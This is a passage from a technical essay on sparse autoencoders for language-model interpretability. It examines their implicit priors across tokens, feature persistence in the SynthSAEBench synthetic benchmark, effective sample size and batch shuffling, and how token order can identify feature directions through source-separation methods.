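For SAEs that have no penalty, Lubana and colleagues simplify the derivation by using Lagrange multipliers to rewrite the limit on active latents as a penalty. This is harmless for TopK, because the limit applies to each token separately. BatchTopK fixes the total for a batch, so an extra latent on one activation leaves one fewer for the others, but the effect is tiny. If n interchangeable activations share a fixed total, the correlation between the counts of any two is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.0002 for a batch of 4,096.

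A penalty can also correspond to more than one Bayesian prior. *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows that the solution to a penalised least-squares problem can be both the peak of the posterior under one prior and the average of the posterior under another. The shape of the prior therefore depends on which reading is used. Under either reading, the prior still treats tokens as independent, at least in the simple case where each unknown has its own noisy measurement, because the estimate for one token ignores the measurements at all the others.

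### An independent prior with dependent latents

An independent prior does not make the fitted strengths independent, because the encoder computes them from the activations instead of drawing them from the prior. Lubana and colleagues leave the encoder out of the prior because the encoder depends on the data. If the direction for French is present in 200 activations in a row, the encoder can detect it in all of them.

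Wrongly assuming independence leaves noise in the estimates that a better prior would remove. Suppose that a feature's strength has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, and that each measurement of it adds independent noise with variance 0.25. Neighbouring measurements then have a correlation of 0.9/1.25 = 0.72. Under an independent Gaussian prior, the best estimate is 0.8 times each measurement, so neighbouring estimates also have a correlation of 0.72. With a prior that included the dependence, each estimate would combine neighbouring measurements, which would remove some of the noise. The noise reduction lost by assuming independence shrinks to zero as the measurements become more precise.

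In practice, the latents of ordinary SAEs do depend on earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues measured persistence along the latents of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, neither of which links tokens. Lubana and colleagues' own results also show some slow structure. They split the activations of a text into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, with about equal energy in each. They compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part with the pattern in the SAE's latents, using a score for which 1 means identical patterns. Three standard types of SAE scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part, so the latents match the fast part more closely but still carry some of the slow signal. The same score for the raw activations would help to show how much of that difference comes from the SAE.

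The same issue arose earlier in sparse coding of images. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) calls the independence assumption behind the L1 penalty a severe limitation, because edges in natural images depend strongly on one another across position, scale and orientation. Yet the textbook success of sparse coding is learning edge detectors from natural images with that same penalty, so a dictionary can evidently be useful even when its prior is false.

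Lubana and colleagues draw a corollary about L0. If the strengths at different tokens are independent and identically distributed, so are the numbers of active latents:

P(‖f(1)‖₀, …, ‖f(T)‖₀) = Πₜ P(‖f(t)‖₀)

They take this to mean that SAEs assume a roughly constant number of active latents. But identical distributions can be as wide as one likes, so the corollary allows the number to vary a great deal from token to token. Only TopK holds it fixed. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, and the L1 and JumpReLU types do not fix even that. (One formula in Lubana and colleagues' appendix does give BatchTopK a penalty for each token's distance from K, but a limit on the average implies no such penalty.)

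In every type of dictionary except TopK, L0 can rise over the course of a text if later tokens have more features. The rising dimension of activations does not show that they do, so this remains unclear.

### When nearby activations get different latents

Proposition 4.2 is about the shape of the data. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface that extends in m directions around an activation x (m is 1 for a curve and 2 for a sheet), and an SAE reconstructs them well with K active latents. If K ≤ m, then according to the proposition, two activations near x have different sets of active latents.

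The proof is by contradiction. If the same K latents were active throughout the region, every reconstruction there would be a sum of the same K directions, so the reconstructions would fill at most K dimensions. The activations fill m dimensions, so if K is less than m, the reconstructions miss some of the activations' variation and the error is large, which contradicts the assumption.

Two details need care. The region must be large compared with the error. If the activations fill a flat, ball-shaped patch of radius r evenly, K fixed latents leave a mean squared error of at least

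r² (m − K)/(m + 2)

and this vanishes as the patch shrinks, so a small enough patch needs no switching. The proof also covers only K < m, which is how the appendix states the result, while the main text has K ≤ m. When K equals m the claim can fail, since two latents can reproduce a patch of a flat sheet without ever switching.

Lubana and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a conversation that runs through the days of a week, in which the activations for the days lie on a ring. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a ring in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose the ring has a radius of 1, the SAE's offset is at its centre, and the SAE has seven latents, one pointing at each day, of which one is active at a time. The SAE then reconstructs every day perfectly. On the ring, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday, but measured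 by latent strengths both pairs are √2 apart, because no two days share a latent. A researcher who looked only at the strengths would not discover that the days form a cycle, since that information survives only in how the directions of the seven latents relate to each other.

Strictly speaking, the proof does not apply to this example. A ring is a curve, so m is 1, and no SAE with an active latent has K below 1. The latents switch here because the ring bends through two dimensions, and a single fixed direction spans only one.

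The argument does not involve time. Shuffling the tokens of every text would not change the ring, its dimension or the SAE's budget, so the SAE would split the ring in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues obtained their ring by putting different days into template sentences, which did not require a text in which one day follows another. They also trained SAEs with 512 latents on synthetic mixtures of known curved shapes in 128 dimensions, and these data had no order either. With very few active latents, the SAEs split each shape across unrelated groups of latents. With around four, a compact group covered each shape, and with many more, several redundant latents fired for each point.

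Splitting can happen without a tight budget. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that 4, 8 or 24 latents divided it into arcs, which were narrower when there were more latents. The penalty favours this division because four latents at right angles need a total strength of 1.41 to reproduce a point midway between two of them, while 24 evenly spaced latents never need more than about 1.01. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the circle.

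Time would matter only if context pushed m above K as a text goes on. The rising dimension of activations that Lubana and colleagues point to does not show this, because their estimate describes the spread of activations across many texts, while m describes the neighbourhood of one activation. In the earlier example of one feature per activation, the estimate reaches 100, but the data around any activation extend in only one direction, as the feature's strength changes. The conference version of the paper keeps Proposition 4.1 and the corollary but omits Proposition 4.2.

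### What a single activation already contains

The model's attention layers add information from earlier tokens to an activation before the SAE receives it. The activation at a comma can carry the language, subject and tone of the passage around it. An encoder that reads one activation can therefore detect a lasting feature at any token where the model represents it. This probably helps explain why past latents corrected so little of the error in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

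However, the model doesn't have to write everything into every activation. A later layer can fetch a fact from the token that holds it, so a single activation may be ambiguous out of context, and no encoder that reads activations one at a time can resolve that ambiguity. The context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues described, whose meaning seems to change from text to text, may be an example.

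When a token-wise SAE misses a lasting property, then, either the activation lacks the information or training has produced a dictionary that does not pick it out. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports an experiment that gives evidence for the second explanation in at least one case. It compares two SAEs trained on activations of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from a large collection of chats between people and AI assistants. Both have 32,768 latents, with an average of 128 active. One is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The other is a nested SAE, trained to reconstruct each token's activation with its whole dictionary and the average activation of a whole turn with half of that dictionary.

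In one chat, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active latents represented digits and numerical reasoning. The nested SAE's most active latents included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle, although its encoder also processes one token at a time. The example is hand-picked, but it shows that single activations can contain a property of the whole response that an ordinary SAE misses. The token-wise loss barely distinguishes the two dictionaries. The nested SAE's reconstruction error on single tokens was 0.167 of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.162 for the ordinary SAE.

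Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, found a larger difference when they changed the SAE's input. They trained one SAE on single activations from Qwen3.5-9B and another on averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They then drew 1,000 latents at random from each and counted those that represented a stable concept rather than just a phrase or a punctuation pattern. The share was 17.2% for single tokens and 34.8% for chunks. They also removed cue words such as "wait" from pieces of reasoning and tested whether latents could detect a change of plan. The chunk SAE detected 66% of cases and the token-wise SAE under 5%.

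These gains come from the input, not from a better prior. Averaging cancels much of the detail that changes from word to word and keeps what lasts, so it exploits the dependence between tokens before the data reach the SAE. The chunk SAE's loss is also a plain sum over chunks, with no term linking them, so by the reasoning of Proposition 4.1 its prior treats chunks as independent. Training a classifier on single activations to detect the same changes of plan would show whether the token-wise SAE lacked the information or only a suitable latent.

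Some weaknesses do follow from training and encoding one token at a time. The SAE's sparsity limit or penalty applies to a lasting feature again at every token. The SAE also cannot use neighbouring activations to settle whether a doubtful feature is present, and its training objective does not favour steady latents over flickering ones that reconstruct equally well. Missing a lasting feature altogether requires a further condition, such as the feature being weak at each token or another dictionary reconstructing almost as well without it. Splitting a ring of weekdays requires a curved feature and either a tight sparsity limit or an L1 penalty, and it would happen just as readily if the tokens were independent.

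## When does independent sampling change the result of a recovery test?

Independent sampling is harmless for a dictionary that reads one activation at a time, as long as the generator reproduces the marginal distribution, which is the distribution of single activations pooled over all positions. The expected loss of such a dictionary depends only on this distribution. Persistence across tokens that leaves it unchanged can slow training, but the same dictionary still minimizes the expected loss. A recovery test with independent sampling can give the wrong result when dependence between tokens also changes the marginal distribution, or when the dictionary uses several tokens at once.

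### Why the order of tokens drops out

Let ℓ(x; θ) be the loss of an SAE with parameters θ on one activation x, including any sparsity penalty. The loss on a data set is the sum of ℓ(x; θ) over its activations, which does not depend on their order. Shuffling the activations therefore does not change the loss of any SAE, or which SAE has the lowest loss.

Adding persistence to a generator produces new data, so here the argument needs expected values. For a text of T tokens,

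E[(1/T) Σₜ ℓ(x(t); θ)] = (1/T) Σₜ E[ℓ(x(t); θ)]

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. Each activation's expected loss depends only on that activation's distribution, and the average of these losses is the expected loss under the marginal distribution. Two generators with the same marginal distribution therefore give every SAE the same expected loss, so an SAE that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. Its MCC is the same for both because the MCC compares only directions. Its F1, which counts how often a latent and a planted feature are active on the same token, is also the same, provided that both generators pair activations with features in the same way.

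Lubana and colleagues found that the SAE's loss implies a prior in which features are independent across tokens. This prior is false for text, but that can't by itself have made the SAE's directions worse, because the same SAE would be optimal for independent draws from the text's marginal distribution.

BatchTopK is a partial exception because its shared budget makes the loss on one token depend on the other tokens in the batch. But in a large batch of unrelated activations, it works almost like a fixed threshold, and Luo and colleagues replace it with one after training.

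Training may also fail to reach a shared optimum. Lyu, Needell and Balzano (2019), in *Online matrix factorization for Markovian data and applications to Network Dictionary Learning*, proved a convergence result for a close relative of the SAE. As data arrive, their algorithm finds a sparse code for each input under an L1 penalty, then updates its dictionary. The data come from a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. If the influence of the chain's starting point fades fast enough, and some technical conditions hold, the dictionary approaches the set of local extrema of the expected loss under the chain's long-run distribution. When the algorithm weights all past data equally, any polynomial rate of fading is fast enough. The theorem does not directly cover SAEs, which compute feature strengths with a learned encoder and train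 by gradient steps.

Gradient descent can itself introduce bias when successive samples are dependent. In *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler problem, linear regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent one data point at a time. With independent data, the average result converges to the right answer. With some Markov chains, it stays off by an amount at least proportional to the step size, however long training lasts. This happens because the current parameters have just been adjusted to the previous data point, which resembles the next one. The bias arises when the regression's errors depend on the data point. An SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features probably meets this condition, because its errors depend on which of the missing features are present.

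### A generator that adds only persistence

To give SynthSAEBench a memory, only its draw of the Gaussian vector g has to change:

g(t) = r g(t − 1) + √(1 − r²) e(t), with e(t) ~ N(0, R)

Here r is a number between 0 and 1, R is the benchmark's original correlation matrix, and the first vector of each text comes from N(0, R) as before. At r = 0 this is the original generator. If g(t − 1) has covariance R, then g(t) has covariance

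r² R + (1 − r²) R = R

A sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so g(t) follows N(0, R) at every position. The later steps that turn g(t) into an activation are unchanged, so each individual activation keeps its distribution, including the correlations and the hierarchy. Only the relation between tokens changes. The correlation between g_i(t) and g_j(t + τ) is now r^τ R_ij.

Two of the later steps should also depend on previous tokens. The benchmark chooses at random among siblings that would fire together, and a new choice at every token would make long-lasting siblings switch on and off. The generator can instead give each sibling a random priority that follows the same kind of recurrence, and activate the sibling with the highest priority. The noise in the strengths can follow such a recurrence too, and neither change affects the distribution of single activations.

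The value of r needs to be chosen carefully because features persist much less than g does. At r = 0.9, a feature with a firing rate of 1% (a threshold of 2.33) has only a 0.54 probability of staying on at the next token, and its average run lasts 2.2 tokens. Raising that probability to 0.9 requires r = 0.9956. Using the same r for every feature also ties a feature's duration to its frequency. At r = 0.9956, before the hierarchy rules apply, the benchmark's most common features have average runs of about 28 tokens and its rarest have average runs of about 7.5.

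In real models, Luo and colleagues found large differences in persistence between latents, so a realistic generator would give each feature its own rᵢ. The noise then has to change. To keep the covariance at R, the noise for features i and j needs the covariance

Q_ij = R_ij (1 − rᵢ rⱼ)

If a designer simply multiplies the old noise by √(1 − rᵢ²) for each feature, the correlation between g_i and g_j shrinks by the factor

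√((1 − rᵢ²)(1 − rⱼ²)) / (1 − rᵢ rⱼ)

For a slow feature with rᵢ = 0.99 and a fast one with rⱼ = 0, this factor is 0.14, so a correlation of 0.05 drops to 0.007. An experimenter who made this mistake would weaken the correlations within tokens while intending to change only the dependence between tokens, and might then attribute the effect to persistence. The noise cannot always be corrected, either, because with these two values of r, no noise can give the pair a correlation above 0.14.

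The problem can be avoided in SynthSAEBench because the benchmark builds g(t) from 25 shared random numbers and one private number per feature. Each number can follow its own recurrence with its own r. The numbers remain standard normal and independent of one another, so g(t) follows N(0, R) for any values of r. At the benchmark's settings, the private number accounts for about three quarters of the variance of each g_i, so its r mostly determines how long the feature lasts.

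### How much data persistence costs

Although persistence leaves the optimum alone, it reduces the information in a given number of tokens. A feature with two states, on and off, makes the cost easy to calculate. Suppose that the feature is on at 1% of tokens and that, once on, it stays on at the next token with probability 0.9. Its average run is 10 tokens. For the firing rate to remain at 1%, the feature must switch on as often as it switches off, so the probability b of switching on satisfies

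0.99 b = 0.01 × 0.1

which gives b = 0.00101 and an average gap of 990 tokens between runs. The correlation between the feature's states at two tokens τ apart is λ^τ, with

λ = 0.9 − 0.00101 ≈ 0.899

Now suppose that someone estimates the firing rate from n consecutive tokens. For large n, the variance of the estimate is

(0.01 × 0.99 / n) × (1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

The first factor is the variance for independent tokens, and the second is 18.8. A single consecutive stream of the benchmark's 200 million training activations would therefore estimate the rate only as well as 10.6 million independent ones, a figure statisticians call the effective sample size. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) states that the number of data points in a time series "exaggerates how much information the sample contains".

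This loss matters little when data are plentiful. With 200 million independent activations, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.07% of the rate. Persistence raises this to 0.3%, but the consecutive stream still contains about 200,000 separate runs of the feature.

The effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. If two such features are otherwise unrelated, the variance of their estimated co-occurrence rate grows by a factor of 9.6 instead of 18.8, because a co-occurrence ends as soon as either feature switches off. The effective sample size also depends on the spacing of runs as well as their average length. The Gaussian generator at r = 0.9956 has the same firing rate and the same average run of 10 tokens, yet its variance grows by a factor of roughly 130. When a feature switches off in this generator, g is usually just below the threshold and soon crosses it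 again, so runs come in clusters separated by long gaps. An experimenter should therefore report the correlation at several distances, since the average run length alone can be misleading.

Dependence between tokens may reduce the effective sample size even more in real text. Luo and colleagues' persistence score, which measures projections rather than firings, falls with distance τ roughly as τ^−0.32. If the correlation between firings fell at the same rate from 0.5 at neighbouring tokens, a text of 512 tokens would estimate a firing rate about as precisely as 8 independent tokens. Adding more texts would then improve the estimate far more than using longer ones.

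General theorems about dependent data give more pessimistic figures because they must cover many functions and worst cases. A common technique divides the sequence into blocks long enough for their starting points to be almost independent. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) notes that this typically divides the sample size by the block length, and aims to avoid that reduction for squared error, which is also the SAE's reconstruction loss. The blocks must be longer when dependence fades more slowly. For Markov chains, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the dependence remaining after k steps by a constant times |λ₂|^k, where λ₂ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. In the two-state example, λ₂ is the 0.899 found above.

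One such bound, quoted in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023), replaces the sample size n with n/(2a), where a is the block length. For the bound to hold with 95% confidence on 200 million tokens of the two-state feature, blocks must be at least 132 tokens long, which leaves an effective sample of about 760,000. The bound is a guarantee and is a poor guide to what an SAE would typically lose. Bresler and colleagues found a smaller effect for regression, where dependence multiplies the error by about the mixing time in the worst case. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain has nearly forgotten its start, which is 13 tokens in the example.

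### Batches and shuffling

Persistence does more damage within a single training step. SynthSAEBench trains on batches of 1,024 activations, and the example feature appears in 10.24 of them on average. If the activations are independent, the count has a standard deviation of 3.2, and a batch contains no firing of the feature at all with probability

0.99^1024 ≈ 0.00003

If they are consecutive tokens of one text, the standard deviation is 13.7. The feature is absent from the whole batch if it is off at the first token and fails to switch on at the next 1,023, which has probability

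0.99 × (1 − 0.00101)^1023 ≈ 0.35

More than a third of the batches then contain no example of the feature, while others contain dozens of very similar examples. The average gradient for fixed parameters does not change, but each step is noisier. Most SAE training uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so gradients that arrive in bursts may also change the average update.

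Long absences could also contribute to dead latents, which have stopped firing altogether and so receive no gradient from the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues list too many tokens per context among the factors that seemed to affect the number of dead latents, along with learning rate, batch size and several others. They give no separate experiment for any of these factors, so this is more an observation from practice than a measured effect.

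Shuffling activations across many texts repairs the batches. Bricken and colleagues drew batches of 8,192 activations from a pool of about 10 billion, with 250 from each context. After a thorough shuffle, the expected number of pairs in a batch that come from the same context is

(8,192 × 8,191 / 2) × 249 / 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.8

out of 33.6 million pairs. To an SAE training on such batches, the data are nearly independent. Shuffling adds no information, however. A shuffled stream of 200 million consecutive tokens still has an effective sample size of 10.6 million for the example feature's firing rate.

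Shuffling all the activations requires storing them, so a practical alternative is to keep a limited buffer of recent activations and draw batches from it at random. Bresler and colleagues analysed a version of this method, called experience replay in reinforcement learning, on data that follow the same recurrence as the generator above with uncorrelated entries. On these data, ordinary gradient descent did no better than discarding most of the points and keeping only those far apart in the sequence. Drawing at random from large buffers made the error shrink faster by a factor of about the square root of the mixing time.

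How training tokens are sampled depends on the dictionary. Luo and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on shuffled individual tokens, the Temporal Sparse Autoencoder (T-SAE) on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and their own Persistent SAE on unbroken sequences of 256 tokens. To compare them, they gave every type about 2,048 tokens per step and 500 million in total. But equal token counts do not mean equal information, because a batch of 2,048 tokens in unbroken sequences comes from only eight texts. The example feature would be missing from about 12% of such batches but almost never from a shuffled batch of the same size. If anything, this puts the Persistent SAE at a disadvantage. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) recommends matching effective sample sizes when comparing models on dependent data, which would be fairer here too.

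### Where independent sampling distorts the test

Firing rates that change with position can alter the marginal distribution of activations. Suppose the number of active features rises steadily from 20 at the start of a text to 48 at the end. The average is 34, as in SynthSAEBench. If features fired independently at fixed rates, the L0 would have a standard deviation of at most 5.8. The rise increases it to nearly 10. A TopK SAE with k = 34 would have 14 latents too many at the start of each text and 14 too few at the end, and a test using a generator with fixed rates would not reveal this problem. If real models behave like this, a generator could imitate the growth without any memory by drawing a random position for each activation and using the firing rates for that position.

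Topics also change the marginal distribution, and probably by more. Suppose two football features each fire at 10% of tokens in the same tenth of all texts, as in the earlier example of burstiness, and fire independently of each other within those texts. Unrelated features with the same overall rate of 1% would fire together at 0.01% of tokens. These two fire together at 0.1%, ten times as often, so their shared topic gives them a correlation of 0.09 on single tokens.

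The SynthSAEBench generator can produce correlations within a token, but its standard correlations are much weaker than that of the football features. With a typical positive correlation of 0.05 in g, two features that each fire on 1% of tokens fire together 1.4 times as often as they would by chance, which is a correlation of 0.004 between their firings. Matching the football features would take a correlation of about 0.43 in g.

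Such correlations can change the directions that an SAE learns. In the toy experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs were trained on 15 million samples. When one feature fired together with four others more often than chance, the SAEs mixed part of its direction into the latents for those four. When it fired with them less often than chance, the SAEs mixed in its direction with a negative sign, and without correlation they did not mix it in at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a smaller effect on the full benchmark, where stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and raised the variance explained. Their correlations came from a random matrix, so the result may not carry over to topics, which would correlate whole groups of features. Here too, a designer could keep independent sampling by drawing a new topic for every activation.

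These two distortions come from using the wrong marginal distribution. Sampling independently from the correct one would remove them for any dictionary trained on shuffled single activations. The remaining distortions depend on the order of the tokens or on which text the tokens come from.

Evaluation can be misleading when training and test tokens come from the same texts. If an experimenter sets aside a random 10% of the tokens in a long text for testing, about 99% of the test tokens have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and that neighbour's label can help predict theirs. For the two-state feature, a rule that ignores the current activation and repeats the previous token's label has precision, recall and F1 of 0.9, compared with an F1 of 0.88 for the best SAE on SynthSAEBench. An SAE is trained without labels and can't apply this rule, but a flexible probe trained on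 a few texts could learn to recognise the passages it was trained on, which would make the SAE look worse by comparison.

Researchers who predict brain recordings from what people hear or read face the same problem. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for this work, includes a control whose inputs contain no information about the content. The similarity between two of these inputs depends only on how close they are in time, and equals exp(−|i − j|/ℓ) for time points i and j and a chosen length ℓ, so any successful prediction must come from timing. Splitting the data by text avoids most of the problem. SynthSAEBench avoids all of it, because every new activation is independent of the training data.

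Independent sampling is least suitable for testing sequence-aware dictionaries, which use several positions of a text in training or encoding. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) assumes that meaning changes smoothly over a text, so the T-SAE's loss rewards agreement between latents at neighbouring tokens. With independent samples, a token is no more similar to its neighbours than to any other token, so the extra loss term can only interfere with reconstruction. The Persistent SAE carries the strengths of its latents forward from token to token, which on independent data would add irrelevant features to each reconstruction. At best, it would learn to carry nothing forward and become an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. On a benchmark like SynthSAEBench, sequence-aware dictionaries would therefore probably tie with token-wise ones or lose to them, however well they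 work on text.

### The missing experiment

No published recovery test appears to vary persistence while holding the marginal distribution fixed. *Crosscoding Through Time* introduces TempBench, a benchmark with two synthetic settings, and uses it to compare conventional and sequence-aware dictionaries, but its abstract does not mention such a control.

The closest experiment may be a small demonstration by Lyu and colleagues on M. C. Escher's print *Cycle*. They learned dictionaries of 100 small patches in two ways, each time from 500 batches of 1,000 patches. In one version, they drew patches independently from the whole image. In the other, they drew patches along a random walk that moved one pixel at a time and wrapped around at the image's edges. Such a walk visits all positions equally often in the long run, so patches have the same marginal distribution in both versions. After few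 iterations, the random walk gave more localised dictionaries, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to its having explored only part of the image. This would be expected if dependence slows learning without changing what is eventually learned. But the image has no planted features, and they compared the dictionaries by eye.

A proper test could use SynthSAEBench with the recurrence above. Four values of r, such as 0, 0.9, 0.9956 and 0.999, would range from independence to very long runs. The generator would produce many separate texts of 512 tokens, each starting from N(0, R). Before training, the experimenter should check that firing rates, joint firing rates and the distribution of L0 agree across the four settings. For each r above 0, one group of SAEs would train on activations shuffled across texts and another on batches of consecutive tokens. Including r = 0, this makes seven conditions,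 so three SAE types and five random seeds would require 105 SAEs. Training them would take about 26 to 35 hours on one H100 at the benchmark's usual speed, plus time to generate the sequences.

If the argument about the marginal distribution is right, the shuffled SAEs should reach nearly the same MCC and F1 at every r. Small differences would be visible because scores on this benchmark vary very little between seeds. The SAEs trained on consecutive tokens should do worse as r grows, most of all on rare features. Longer training with a smaller step size should close much of that gap, unless too many latents have died. Any remaining shortfall in the shuffled group could be due to the smaller effective sample size, so the experimenter should repeat the largest r with several times as many texts.

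The test also needs a condition in which the scores should change. The experimenter could give each text a topic that raises the rates of a group of features, while keeping every feature's overall rate the same, and then shuffle the activations. If the scores changed in this condition but did not vary with r, the cause would be the correlation between features within single activations. A generator with independent tokens could reproduce that correlation by drawing a topic for each token.

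## What can the order of tokens reveal that single activations cannot?

A dictionary that treats each activation separately can learn only what the marginal distribution of activations determines. For sparse features, this distribution usually determines the directions in principle, so enough data can make up for ignoring the order of tokens. For features that are active on most tokens with roughly Gaussian strengths, it may not determine the directions, however much data there is. The relation between neighbouring tokens can then determine them. The theorems about when this works come mainly from signal processing, and most don't cover superposition because they assume no more features than dimensions.

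### Identifiability

Independent component analysis (ICA) studies mixtures of the form

x = A s

where s is a list of independent hidden signals, or sources, and A is an unknown matrix. For an activation, the sources are the feature strengths and the columns of A are the feature directions. The model is identifiable if the distribution of x determines A, so that unlimited samples would rule out every other matrix. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, as Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, explains. Reordering the sources together with their columns leaves x unchanged, and so does doubling a source while halving its column. Neither affects the MCC, which ignores order and scale.

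Gaussian sources are a more serious problem. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so no rotation changes it. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, start from Pierre Comon's classical theorem that if there are as many sources as dimensions and A is invertible, the model is identifiable exactly when at most one source is Gaussian.

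### Finding a rotation from neighbouring samples

Take two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 and mix them by a rotation of 30 degrees:

x₁ = 0.87 s₁ − 0.50 s₂

x₂ = 0.50 s₁ + 0.87 s₂

The variance of x₁ is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, the variance of x₂ is also 1, and their covariance is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, as it would be for any other angle. The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so single samples contain no information about the angle.

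Now let the sources be time series, with correlations between successive values of 0.9 for s₁ and 0.1 for s₂. The averages of xᵢ(t) xⱼ(t + 1) form the lag-one covariance matrix. With R for the rotation, it is

R diag(0.9, 0.1) Rᵀ = [[0.70, 0.35], [0.35, 0.30]]

The upper left entry, for example, is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1. This matrix has the eigenvectors (0.87, 0.50), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (−0.50, 0.87), with eigenvalue 0.1. They are the columns of the rotation, so we can recover the angle from the order of the samples. Shuffling the samples would reduce every entry to about zero and remove this information.

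The method fails if the two sources are equally persistent. If both have a correlation of 0.5, the lag-one covariance is 0.5 times the identity, so every vector is an eigenvector and the eigenvectors don't determine the angle. If the correlations are nearly equal, the angle is determined but hard to estimate, because a small error in the matrix turns the eigenvectors by roughly that error divided by the gap between the eigenvalues. With correlations of 0.52 and 0.48, the gap is 0.04 instead of 0.8, so the same accuracy takes about 400 times as much data, other things being equal.

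Signal processing researchers call this approach second-order source separation, because it uses only covariances. *A review of second‐order blind identification methods* (Pan, Matilainen and colleagues, 2021) describes its two standard algorithms. AMUSE first rescales the data so that their covariance is the identity, then computes the eigenvectors of the covariance at one chosen lag. SOBI looks for a single rotation that makes the covariances at several lags as close to diagonal as possible. Using several lags can help when two sources have the same correlation at one of them. If s₁ has correlations of 0.5 and 0.25 at lags one and two, and s₂ has 0.5 and 0, the angle can be found from lag two but not from lag one. Many applications use lags 1 to 12, a choice that Pan and colleagues call arbitrary.

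Luo and colleagues found that features in language models differ in persistence, and this method can use those differences to separate features. But if the lag-one correlations of 768 features were spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighboring values would be only 0.0013 apart. Lag-one covariances might separate persistent features as a group from short-lived ones long before they separated individual features within either group.

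### Slowness, segments and sparse changes

*Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) assumes that useful features change slowly even when the raw input changes quickly. It applies a fixed set of nonlinear functions to the input and finds the combinations of their outputs that change least over time. Each combination must have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the others, which excludes constants and repeats. The method is guaranteed to find the slowest combinations within the chosen family of functions, but these may not be the true sources.

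In the linear case, it often does find the true sources. For a signal u with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared change is

⟨(u(t + 1) − u(t))²⟩ = 2 − 2⟨u(t) u(t + 1)⟩

so the slowest signal is the one with the highest lag-one correlation. In the rotation example, the average squared change is 0.2 for s₁, 1.8 for s₂ and 0.6 for the mixture x₁. Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *What Is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?*, proved that linear slow feature analysis is equivalent to second-order separation with a lag of one. It therefore has the same weakness, since any mixture of two equally slow sources is as slow as they are. Blaschke and colleagues also point out that the direction of time doesn't matter. Reading a text's activations backwards would give the same features, because the method uses only which tokens are neighbours.

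Time-contrastive learning needs only the segment each token came from, not which tokens are neighbours. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, divide a time series into segments and train a neural network to classify data points by segment. They assume that the sources are independent and that their distributions change from segment to segment, for instance in variance. The mixing may be nonlinear but must be smooth and invertible, and the sources must not all change in step. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the network's last hidden layer then contains a linear mixture of fixed functions of each source, such as its square or absolute value, and ordinary ICA can undo this mixture.

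This is a strong result because, with nonlinear mixing, independent samples cannot identify the sources even if none of them is Gaussian. But time-contrastive learning uses changes in distribution between segments, not dependence from one token to the next, so shuffling the tokens within each segment would not affect it. For text, the segments could be documents, and the distribution could change because some topics make certain features more variable.

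Temporal sparse coding assumes that most sources barely change at each step while a few change a lot. In the model of Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, the sources z(t − 1) are independent standard Gaussians, and the next values have the density

p(z(t) | z(t − 1)) ∝ Πᵢ exp(−λ |zᵢ(t) − zᵢ(t − 1)|^α)

where λ sets the typical size of a change and α its sparsity. If α is 2, the density depends only on the length of the step from z(t − 1) to z(t), so rotating the sources changes nothing. If α is 1, it depends on the sum of the absolute changes. A step of length 1 along a single source then has a sum of 1, but along axes rotated by 30 degrees the same step has a sum of 0.87 + 0.50 = 1.37. Large changes therefore tend to follow the true axes.

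Klindt and colleagues proved that for any α below 2, pairs of neighbouring observations determine the sources up to order and sign. The mixing can be nonlinear as long as different source values never produce the same observation, but the learned model must have the right λ and α. The theorem assumes that all sources share one λ and one α, so it covers equally persistent sources, which AMUSE cannot separate. Klindt and colleagues also found sparse changes in position and size across more than 300,000 transitions of object outlines from natural videos, with a best-fit α of around 0.5. A language feature that switches on, keeps a steady strength for a passage and then switches off would also have sparse changes.

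### What sparsity already determines

The Gaussian case is a poor description of most planted features. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of departure from a Gaussian, is 0 for a Gaussian. Suppose that a source is zero except with probability p, when its value is standard normal. Its excess kurtosis is

3/p − 3

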